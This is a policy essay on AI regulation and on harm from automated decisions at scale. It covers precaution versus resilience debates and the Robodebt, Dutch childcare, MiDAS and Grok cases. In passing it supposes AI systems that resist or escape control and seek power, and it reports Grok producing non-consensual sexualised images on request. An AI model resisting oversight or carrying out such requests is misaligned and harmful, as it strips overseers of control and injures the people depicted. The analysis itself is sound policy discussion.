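Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, represents the first group. The institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises his idea of "permissionless innovation", which is that people should be free to experiment with a technology unless it poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses. As Winter and Bullock describe his approach, the government would enforce existing laws and help the industry regulate itself through "soft law", standards and guidance without legal force.

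Under this approach, the benefits agency could let its model decide claims without prior approval, and a claimant it wrongly refused could appeal or sue, just as she could if a caseworker had made the mistake. Nobody would have to predict the model's errors. The drawback is that the evidence of those errors comes from harm to the first people affected, as it did in Michigan.

In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer accepts that the case for precaution is stronger when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". If a harm must meet all five conditions, this standard is very demanding. A 5% chance of a disaster that kills millions is not "highly probable", and once the disaster is immediate, it may be too late to write a rule. The standard would be easier to defend as a sliding scale, with worse harms justifying precaution at lower probabilities.

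His main cautionary example is nuclear power, which he says precautionary regulation has essentially eliminated. He exaggerates, since reactors still supply nearly a fifth of American electricity, but the loss he has in mind is real, and the AI Futures Project, which disagrees with him about AI, also regrets it.

By September 2026, Thierer had much more to oppose, including proposals for moratoria, government "kill switches", nationalised AI companies and a licensing system like the one for new drugs. His reply in City Journal, *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety*, draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no planner knows enough to direct a whole society. Thierer thinks the same is true of anyone who tries to align AI with human values from above, and he asks whose values those would be.

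This is a good objection to an agency that would choose an AI system's values for everyone. It is much weaker against a rule that developers must test whether a model helps people make a pathogen, because the regulator would need to understand one product rather than a whole economy. A few companies also already choose the values of AI systems for all their users, so keeping the government out doesn't leave that choice to millions of individuals.

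The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced that month. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), which Thierer wrote with Nicholas Thielman, objects to its prison sentences of up to 20 years, its indefinite pause and its new cabinet-level department. They cite a projection that companies will invest $10.3 trillion in AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032, but that figure is planned spending and does not measure what the country would lose. They also argue that the ban contradicts Sanders' earlier proposal for the public to own half of the leading AI companies, because it would make that half worth less. Sanders could reply that he wants the industry to be safer and the public to own a share of what remains.

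Some opponents of early restriction would accept new legislation. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the Congress elected in November to want heavy-handed rules but to face a president who prefers light ones. Londono thinks this could produce a light-touch law that deals with the main concerns.

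### Derek Thompson's challenge

Narayanan and Kapoor explain their objection to restrictions most fully in an exchange with the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) calls their 2025 essay one of the best and wisest pieces he has seen about AI. He agrees that the economy has so far behaved as they would expect. Growth was average, unemployment was under 5%, and employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable.

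Thompson then asks what happens if they are wrong. Cars changed the world too, Thompson writes, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". AI that writes its own code could start a cycle in which each model builds a better one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives this a 60% chance of happening by 2028. The first country to reach that point might gain a lasting advantage over its rivals.

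Even a normal technology can be very dangerous at first. One of Thompson's own examples of normality is the period of "safety chaos" in American coal mining before regulation caught up. In 1907 alone, more than 3,000 miners died at work.

Kapoor and Narayanan replied two weeks later in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By their account, Thompson thinks AI is abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities, for example in hacking and biology, that even its developers do not foresee. He says that treating it as abnormal would compel the government to stop companies from selling products that are "too dangerous". Kapoor and Narayanan infer that he supports such rules, but they admit that he is vague about the details and that they had to work these out themselves, so they are arguing partly against their own reconstruction.

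They also concede that their prediction of AI spreading slowly applies to jobs and the economy but not to criminals, who can use AI without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. The risk of misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

Kapoor and Narayanan treat "extraordinary" as a matter of degree. The more of these features a government measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

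- **It is precautionary.** It restricts people because of harm that someone expects, not harm that has happened. It is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive measure would also work.
- **It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm.** For example, a limit on releasing models falls on the companies that make them and on their honest users, not on the criminals who misuse them.
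- **It bypasses normal government.** It relies on emergency declarations or executive orders, which avoid the usual democratic checks.

Suppose a legislature required the benefits agency to have a person review every refusal, before any model had wrongly refused anyone. The rule would be precautionary, but it would restrict the agency that would cause the harm, and it would go through the normal process. If the president instead used emergency powers to stop the developer from selling the model to anyone, the order would have all three features, because it would be precautionary, restrict someone other than the agency causing the harm, and bypass the normal process. The standard therefore leaves room for many early rules about how organisations use AI.

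The objection that early restriction burdens bystanders fits some dangers better than others. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the developer is at most indirectly responsible. If the model escapes the developer's control and attacks the hospital, the developer is much more like the owner of a faulty reactor, and restricting it does not burden a bystander. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act mainly targets loss of control. It would also go through Congress, so the only clearly extraordinary thing about it is that it is precautionary.

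### Bomb-making instructions and encryption

Kapoor and Narayanan support their case with two American attempts to restrict digital technology.

| | What the government feared | What it tried | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bomb-making information** | People could learn from the internet how to make bombs | After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a bill by Senator Dianne Feinstein would have made it a crime to distribute any such information online | The bill that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime through their instructions |
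| **Encryption software** | Criminals could communicate without the police being able to read their messages | Export controls, a proposal for built-in government access, and a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software | Court rulings and executive action rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping |

The restriction in the encryption case could have blocked enormous benefits if it had lasted. As in the bomb-making case, a legislature can sometimes keep the useful part of a restriction by aiming it at people who knowingly do harm.

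We can learn little from either case about a danger on the scale of a pandemic. Encryption helped some criminals hide, but society could absorb that harm. Officials and judges were also able to undo the controls, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan worry that restrictions on AI would permanently expand government power. They acknowledge that the public has accepted new powers at other times. After the invention of dynamite, for example, a wave of terrorism contributed to the growth of government surveillance.

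### Nonproliferation

Nonproliferation means limiting how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI. Governments could do this by controlling chip exports, licensing developers, or banning open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough computing power can run or alter them.

The term "nonproliferation" comes from nuclear weapons policy, and Kapoor and Narayanan think the comparison shows why the approach would fail for AI. Nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It has been at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They see no equivalent physical bottleneck for AI. The main techniques are public, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep dangerous abilities scarce,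 a government would have to keep adding controls, perhaps requiring approval for every release or restricting where researchers can move. Kapoor and Narayanan want anyone who favours such measures to state in advance where they would stop.

Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that nonproliferation creates a single point of failure. If the plan is to keep a model secret, one theft or leak can defeat it, and a society that relied on secrecy may have few other defences. Restrictions would also leave fewer companies in the market, so more products would use the same model and share its flaws, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows. Only researchers inside the few remaining companies would have the access that some safety research requires.

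The claim about bottlenecks is a little too strong. Training the most advanced models takes many specialised chips, and the United States already controls their export. Kapoor and Narayanan consider those controls a modest intervention but doubt they can keep dangerous abilities out of reach for long, because people can download open models or pay to use closed ones online.

A delay of a few months can still be useful. If a new model can find flaws in hospital software and hospitals need three months to repair them, a three-month delay might prevent most of the attacks, but it will prevent few if the repairs take three years. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a short delay can help, and say that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. Their objection is strongest against governments that restrict access and then do nothing with the time they gain.

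### Resilience as the alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience, and their 2025 essay sorts the ways of doing so into four groups.

| Group | Examples | If AI became extremely powerful |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Still useful |
| Building the capacity for good policy and defences | Research on risks, transparency rules for developers, technical experts in government, international cooperation | Still useful |
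| Defending against AI risks directly | Early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers | Still useful |
| Spreading AI and control over it more widely | Open model releases, more competition, AI tools for defenders, several regulators instead of one | Could make the AI harder to control |

If the main danger is people misusing AI, it helps to give defenders good models and prevent any one company or government from having too much power. But these measures could backfire if the danger is an AI system that resists control, because they put that system in more hands and leave nobody in a position to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing the measures cautiously for now and being ready to change course.

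Some of these policies are easier to reverse than others. A government can merge two regulators again, but a developer can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Open release also seems to fail Narayanan and Kapoor's own test, which is to prefer policies that do no harm if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

Cybersecurity is Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence for resilience. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies improved their software and paid people to report flaws, and nobody restricted access to computers. Automated programs have been better than people at finding flaws for years and are free to download, yet defenders have gained more from them than attackers have. The change was still painful, and they note that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

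Biological attacks may be harder to defend against than software attacks, because developers can send a software fix to millions of computers within days, while a vaccine usually takes much longer to develop and distribute. *ai is not normal technology*, a critical response on the forum LessWrong, calls engineered pathogens the most concrete catastrophic risk and points out that AI could cause a catastrophe without acting on its own, just by making the work easier for a person. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such a person would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can intervene at those stages, for example by having suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA. This is sensible and would also help against attacks that don't involve AI. But mandatory screening burdens suppliers and honest customers, so resilience and restriction are not as distinct as Kapoor and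 Narayanan suggest.

### Why governments have neglected resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done little to build resilience. Restricting a few AI companies might take only a presidential order, but resilience requires legislators to fund it, agencies to work together, and thousands of schools, hospitals and small utilities to improve their defences. They write that the US federal government "isn't exactly well known for being competent" at such tasks. By May 2026, it had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

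This admission weakens their argument. If a government can restrict AI but is unlikely to build resilience, its realistic choice may be between restriction and doing nothing. Kapoor and Narayanan recognize the problem and warn that governments that don't invest in resilience may be forced into more burdensome and less effective restrictions. They would still focus on fixing ordinary policymaking, because that would help with every later technology too. That is a good reason to start, but governments would still have to decide what to do about a dangerous model that appears before policymaking is fixed.

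### Speculative risks and missing probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor reject choosing between these AI policies by estimating how likely each danger is and comparing the expected costs and benefits. They say that a sound estimate can come from similar past events, as when an insurer uses records of car accidents, or from a precise model, as when a poker player calculates the odds of a hand. AI catastrophe has neither, so the estimates are personal judgments and often differ by a factor of ten or more. Even one person's estimate can change a lot, as Carlsmith's did within a year.

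They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could find out whether it is. For example, in early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements resolved the question. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade is not speculative in this sense, because no measurement today can reveal what governments will decide.

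*AI is not normal technology* replies that AI is more like nuclear war, because the outcome depends on billions of decisions about how to use AI. Both comparisons seem partly right. Researchers may be able to discover whether a training method produces systems that seek power, but not whether a company in a hurry will use that method anyway.

A speculative risk can still deserve attention. Astronomers watched the asteroid 2024 YR4 closely because the danger might have been real. Unlike AI researchers, they had a reliable way to find out and knew the date by which they needed an answer.

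### Restrictions that people can reasonably reject

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, independently of any probability estimate, that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, a government may fund defences against a danger that many citizens doubt, but it needs a justification those citizens could accept before it requires a licence to build a model. In their experience, this concern motivated many of the scholars who opposed California's SB 1047, because the bill's supporters relied on premises those scholars did not share.

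The principle explains why even a sincere forecast of catastrophe is a poor basis for sending someone to prison. It less clearly favours leaving developers alone. A person who thinks a new model might kill her can also reasonably reject the belief that it is safe, and nobody asked for her consent before the release. Taxpayers who doubt the danger also have to pay for the defences. The principle may therefore be a stronger argument for light measures over heavy ones than for inaction over action.

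### Deciding without an estimate

A legislature considering a licensing bill must pass or reject it, even if nobody can say how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose the scheme would cost 2 units and, if the danger were real, prevent losses of 40. It would break even if the danger had a 5% chance of being real. Legislators who reject the bill because of its cost are acting as if the chance is lower than that, even if they never state a number.

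Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the figure of 40 is also a guess and that the true number might be negative, since they think nonproliferation could make a catastrophe more likely. That is a coherent reason to vote no, but it relies on a judgment about the scheme's effects that also has no reference class or precise model behind it.

The expected-benefit calculation often can't settle whether a scheme is worth the money. If experts' estimates range from 0.1% to 10%, the expected benefit ranges from 0.04 units to 4, so the scheme could be a waste of money or a bargain. *ai is not normal technology* argues that the potential harm is so large that a low probability should not matter much. This argument is too broad, because if the possible disaster were large enough, it would justify almost any restriction, including one that probably wouldn't work.

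Narayanan and Kapoor propose a better response to the uncertainty, which is to begin with measures that are worthwhile across the whole range of outcomes. This approach works well for incident reporting and hospital defences, but it can't show that those measures are enough. Their essay describes what they consider the "median outcome", which is itself a rough claim about likelihood. That claim is compatible with a 5% or even a 20% chance of something far worse, which is mostly what early restriction is meant to address.

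Their more recent work takes this possibility more seriously. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends their framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. The AI Futures Project expects AI to do this and thinks it would make the framework's arguments about what AI can't do irrelevant. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether AI will improve itself, which researchers can try to measure.

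On November 10, 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They still expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they want resilience to become central to managing the risks. In their first tests of whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. On the same day, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI that greatly accelerates research. Both findings could be correct, because AI can greatly speed up research while people still choose the questions and judge the answers.

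## Does scale turn ordinary errors into serious harm?

A model that gets 1% of its decisions wrong sounds fairly safe, and in a small office it might be. How much harm to expect depends on four numbers:

expected harm = decisions × error rate × share of errors that nobody catches × damage per error

Suppose the benefits agency's caseworkers review 20,000 claims a year and wrongly stop 5% of them. Appeals fix half of these mistakes in time, so 500 families miss a payment. The agency then has a model review a million claims a year. The model wrongly stops only 1% of them, a fifth of the caseworkers' error rate, and appeals still fix half of the mistakes in time. But 5,000 families now miss a payment, ten times as many as before, because the model reviews fifty times as many claims.

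The comparison makes the model look a little worse than it should, because caseworkers would also have harmed 25,000 families if they had reviewed a million claims. But the agency could never have afforded that many reviews by hand, so automation can increase the total harm just by making each decision cheaper and letting the agency make more of them.

Appeals may not keep up either. If the appeals office can correct 500 mistakes a year, it fixes half of the caseworkers' 1,000 but only a twentieth of the model's 10,000, so 9,500 families miss a payment.

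### ChatGPT users in distress

Small percentages of a very large number of users are still a lot of people. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the numbers at 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. (Some people are in both groups, so the two figures don't add up to a total.)

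These people are at risk, but ChatGPT may have harmed few of them, and many would have been in distress without it. In US government surveys, more than 1% of adults say they made a suicide plan in the past year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many such users. Comparing a weekly share of users with a yearly share of adults can't show whether ChatGPT's users are worse off than other people.

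The count is also uncertain. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer people, and when a condition is rare, false alarms can make up a large share of the people flagged. Suppose 0.1% of users were at risk, and OpenAI's system detected 90% of them but also flagged 0.06% of everyone else. It would flag 720,000 people correctly and about 480,000 by mistake, so two fifths of the 1.2 million total would be wrong.

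Estimating harm from the number of people at risk also requires knowing how often ChatGPT responds badly and how often a bad response makes things worse. If both rates were 1%, ChatGPT would make things worse for 120 of the 1.2 million people each week. If both were 10%, it would do so for 12,000. Good responses also help some people, for example by directing them to a crisis line, so the net effect could be positive.

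OpenAI has published some evidence on how often its models fail. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its automated graders judged 91% of the updated GPT-5 model's responses acceptable, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations that models tend to fail on, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower. What counts as a failure is also partly a matter of opinion, since clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

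OpenAI also estimates that the update reduced the rate of unacceptable responses in real conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. But if the number of such conversations nearly tripled, there would be as many unacceptable responses as before.

Evidence on the second number is much harder to get. The Australian Psychological Society mentions one family's allegation that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life. A court can decide whether the product contributed to a particular death, but its ruling would not show how many other users the product had harmed or helped. A company could find out by giving a safer version to a random half of users first and comparing outcomes in the two groups, though it would need a good reason to withhold the safer version from the other half.

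### Robodebt

Government decisions leave better records. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme called Robodebt to recover what it thought were welfare overpayments. The software took a person's yearly earnings from tax records, averaged them by fortnight over the period her employer had given, often the whole year, and compared the average with the income she had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher and she did not explain the difference, the department sent her a debt notice.

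Suppose a casual worker earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She correctly reported no income for those 13 fortnights. Robodebt would have spread her earnings evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and counted A$13,000 as income she had hidden while on benefits.

The software averaged income correctly, but the law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not comply. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the official inquiry's overview, describes how officials avoided the problem by giving cabinet a proposal that did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way the government assessed income would not change.

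For years the department had compared tax records with reported income, but only to choose about 20,000 files a year for an officer to investigate. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week. It left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. It also expected them to document earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

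In trials, only about 40% of people got in touch, and the system averaged the income of anyone who did not respond. By late January 2017, 76% of the people subject to the online scheme had debts based on averaging.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) reports that the government unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. The government recovered A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, so nearly nine in ten lost money that it later had to refund. Some of the 433,000 owed something, but nobody knows how many, so 433,000 overstates the number who owed nothing.

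The harm went beyond money. One mother told the court that her son had killed himself after the government demanded a debt she says he did not owe. Osborne reports in *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* that the inquiry devoted a chapter to suicides associated with the scheme. Individual deaths may have led the departments to review those cases, but not the scheme as a whole.

### Why Robodebt lasted four years

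By Christmas 2016, newspapers were reporting many cases of people with obviously wrong debts, and the department paused the scheme in January. But it restarted the scheme after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported in April 2017 that the scheme met legal requirements.

Officials had misled him. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had done so intentionally, and that another had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the cabinet proposal. The commission cleared the four other people it investigated of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution, partly because key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

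Appeals did not stop the scheme either. They corrected a few errors but did not change the error rate in the formula. Several tribunal members ruled that an average could not prove a debt, but the department fixed those individual cases and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish the rulings, which made it easier for the department to continue.

The government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019, after its top legal adviser told it that averages could not prove a debt. It refunded or cancelled the debts and paid A$112 million to settle a class action. The judge who approved the settlement saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and preferred a "stuff-up" to a conspiracy as the explanation. Two years later, the official inquiry described "dishonesty and collusion", in a passage that APRA's *Robodebt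 Royal Commission* (2024) quotes. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), the inquiry had obtained important evidence that was not available to the claimants and their lawyers at the time of the settlement.

Claimants used this evidence to seek more money. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the court approved another A$475 million in compensation on June 23, 2026, and that people who asked for an individual assessment should start receiving payments in mid-2028. That will be more than 13 years after the first legal warning. About 125,000 people will share the money, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. That averages A$3,800 each before the litigation funder takes its share.

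SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Most of that seems to be debts the government should never have raised. Still, it had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, introduced a statistical model in 2013 to choose which applications its staff should check. The model used lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. The country's data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was discriminatory.

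A second rule, unrelated to the model, probably caused more of the harm. If parents could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the authority demanded the whole benefit back, even if only a small part of the payment was missing. A family that could not account for a few hundred euros could therefore owe tens of thousands.

An in-house lawyer warned in March 2017 that the authority had acted unlawfully towards one group of parents and should compensate them. The national ombudsman criticised the handling of the same cases that August. But the highest administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years and did not change its position until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the next month. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.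 Each was entitled to at least €30,000, and many were still waiting for a decision on further losses.

The scandal also shows how hard it can be to establish what an error caused. Statistics Netherlands found that more than 1,600 children of affected parents had gone into care. When it compared these families with similar unaffected ones, it found no clear sign that the scandal had made going into care more likely. The debts may still have been decisive for some families, but the 1,600 children, much like OpenAI's 1.2 million users, are a count of people in trouble, whatever the cause.

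### Michigan's fraud detector

MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment system, began operating in October 2013. It searched for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. One of its methods, much like Robodebt's, spread a worker's earnings evenly over three months and treated any mismatch with her weekly claims as a sign of fraud.

The system then sent her a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer used. If she did not reply in time, it could find her guilty of fraud without anyone reviewing the case. She had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and the state could take the money from her wages or tax refunds.

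Michigan later reviewed about 63,000 of these findings. Software alone had made about 40,000 of them, and 85% of those were wrong. Staff had been involved in the other 22,600 or so, and 44% of those were wrong. Together this comes to roughly 44,000 false findings. (The more familiar figure of just over 20,000 comes from an earlier and smaller review.)

Human involvement seems to have halved the error rate, but the rate remained very high. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups of cases may have differed in difficulty, and the staff started from the software's accusations.

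Claimants sued in 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automatic findings later that year. It had refunded about $21 million by 2017. In 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million, after its supreme court allowed claimants to seek damages.

| | First clear warning | Halt | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robodebt** | Late 2014, from government lawyers | November 2019 | Refunds from 2020, settlements in 2021 and 2026, some payments due from 2028 |
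| **Dutch childcare benefits** | March 2017, from an in-house lawyer | October 2019, when the court rejected the all-or-nothing rule | From 2020, and unfinished in 2025 |
| **MiDAS** | By April 2015, when claimants sued | Late 2015 | Refunds by 2017, settlement in 2022 |

The delay in stopping an automated system matters as much as its error rate, because the system repeats the same mistake until somebody stops it. In Australia and the Netherlands, the government's own lawyers gave the first warnings, so a lack of information did not cause the delay.

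### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, harmed people in a different way, by doing what its users asked. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began replying to photographs of women, and sometimes children, asking Grok to put them in a bikini or remove their clothes. Grok posted the results publicly, often where the person in the photograph could see them.

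The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted in that time, found that about 65% of the sample were sexualised, and applied that share to all the images. The sample is large enough to make the 3 million figure fairly precise, but the figure for children rests on only about a hundred images, so chance alone could make it wrong by a fifth in either direction.

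The uncertainty about what the images show is greater than the uncertainty from sampling. The group counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised and did not examine the users' requests, so it couldn't tell how many images showed real people who had not consented. Some users were editing pictures of themselves, and some of the people in the images did not exist. Even if only a tenth of the images showed real people without their consent, that would be 300,000 in 11 days.

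Governments reacted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on January 12, 2026, and the European Commission followed with its own two weeks later. X first limited image requests to paying users and then said it had stopped Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes.

The response was much faster than in any of the benefits cases, probably because anyone could see the images, whereas a debt notice reaches one person, who may assume the mistake is hers. But a fast response could do little to help people whose pictures had already spread.

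### Would a more capable system have helped?

A more capable system would probably have accused fewer innocent people in Michigan, because MiDAS was bad at distinguishing fraud from an honest mistake or a quirk of payroll records. But the agency had also let the software rule that people who did not reply had committed fraud, and a more capable system with the same instructions would have ruled that way too.

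Robodebt is more complicated. A modern language model could have read payslips, contacted employers and worked out someone's earnings for each fortnight, at a much lower cost than an officer. That would have removed one reason for averaging. But officials knew that averaging was legally doubtful and used it anyway, and accurate calculations would have produced fewer debts. If the government mainly wanted the savings, it might have used the better software to write more persuasive demands.

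In the Netherlands, a better risk model could have spared many foreign parents an unfair check, but staff would still have applied the all-or-nothing rule to whichever parents the model picked.

Grok should have refused more requests. Recognising that a photograph shows a real person, or a child, takes some capability, but xAI could have prevented most of the harm by not letting users publicly edit strangers' photographs. Without that restriction, a more capable image model would only have made more convincing fakes.

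So most of the damage came from the authority that people gave these systems, though Michigan comes closest to being an exception. This supports the view that a system's power matters more than its intelligence, at least for harm of this size. It also suggests that better models won't prevent another failure like Robodebt unless the organisations that use them want to find their own mistakes.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies tell people when software makes decisions, give them a clear way to seek review, and publish the rules so that independent experts can check them. Publishing the rules would have helped with Robodebt, because anyone who has had casual work could have spotted the flaw in averaging. The commission did not conclude that governments should stop automating. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*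 quotes its remark that governments must grapple with what automation "done well" means.

### What case reports leave out

These cases, like the 283 that Raji and colleagues collected, are all failures, so they can't show how often automated decisions go wrong. Estimating that would require knowing how many similar systems governments use and how many of them work.

Incident databases have the same problem. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm mostly from the news, recorded 233 incidents in 2024, about 56% more than in 2023. The rise could mean that AI was causing more harm, that more people were using it, or that journalists had become more interested. If use had doubled, a 56% increase would mean fewer recorded incidents per use. The database also counts events rather than victims, so Robodebt, with its 433,000 people, can be one entry, just as a single embarrassing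 chatbot reply can. It is useful for learning what kinds of failure happen, but much less useful for measuring how common or serious they are.

Case reports also include little information about the human process that came before. Australian officers who investigated 20,000 files a year surely made mistakes, and some overpayments went unnoticed because nobody had time to look. Without an error rate for those officers, nobody can calculate how much extra harm the software caused per decision. The total is easier to judge, because even if every decision the officers made had been wrong, they would have needed more than 20 years to reach 433,000 people.

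The body that the royal commission proposed to monitor and audit automated decisions could fill some of these gaps if it checked a random sample of cases from every system. Agencies could also have experienced staff recheck a random sample of a few hundred human decisions before they automate.

### What 272 experts expect

Because there is so little systematic data, some researchers have asked experts instead. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

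The average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies take no new precautions. The study defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is only about $12 for each person on Earth. Many small errors could therefore add up to a catastrophe without killing anyone. By the same measure, Robodebt would count as "severe", one level below.

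The experts rated false or misleading information that AI systems spread by accident among the five most severe risks. Of the risks listed, this is about the closest to an ordinary error. They gave it a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities such as designing weapons. Yet they ranked overreliance and unsafe use only 20th for severity, which is hard to reconcile with the first rating because a false answer does most of its harm when somebody relies on it.

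Overreliance rose to eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about conspicuous risks outside their own field, or that the severity scale misses something they care about. Either way, the exact ranking doesn't mean much.

The probabilities are opinions, and there are reasons to think they are too high. Some of the experts volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The experts also rated the severity only of risks in their own areas, which they may take especially seriously. In earlier research, subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records did.

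Combining the figures would also be a mistake because the risks overlap. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, but Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results this way.

The experts agreed more about who is exposed, rating users and the wider public as the most vulnerable to nearly every risk. They assigned most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose models. None of the three benefits systems used a general-purpose model, so there was no such developer to hold responsible, and the governments that should have protected people from the software were using it themselves.

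## Do many systems fail together?

Robodebt was a single system that repeated the same mistake. A country may have thousands of AI systems in separate organisations. If those systems fail at different times, organisations whose systems still work can help the others. Correlated failure means that many systems fail together because they share a model, a supplier, data or a trigger.

Suppose 1,000 local benefits offices each use a model that has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. On average, 10 offices lose their model each day. How far the number strays from 10 depends on ρ, the correlation between the failures of any two models. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. For n systems that each fail with probability p,

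variance of the number of failures = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, a rough measure of how much the daily number varies.

| Correlation (ρ) | Average failures per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 55 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 |

Even a tiny correlation matters, because 1,000 offices make almost 500,000 pairs.

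A correlation of 0.3 could mean that nothing fails on most days, but about once a month a shared fault stops around 307 offices at once. Suppose the government has a relief team that can cover 50 offices. If failures were independent, the team would practically never need to cover more than 30. When the shared fault occurs, about 250 offices would have no help that day.

Correlation between failures increases the expected harm when the damage per failure rises with the number of failures, as it does once the relief team runs out. If the damage per failure were constant, correlation would not change the expected harm. Correlation also has one advantage, because people will notice 307 offices stopping on the same morning but may mistake ten scattered failures a day for ordinary bad luck.

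### When every firm buys the best algorithm

Algorithmic monoculture is when many organisations make decisions with the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field planted with a single crop variety. The obvious danger is a shock that the algorithm can't handle, but *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can also do harm when nothing unusual happens.

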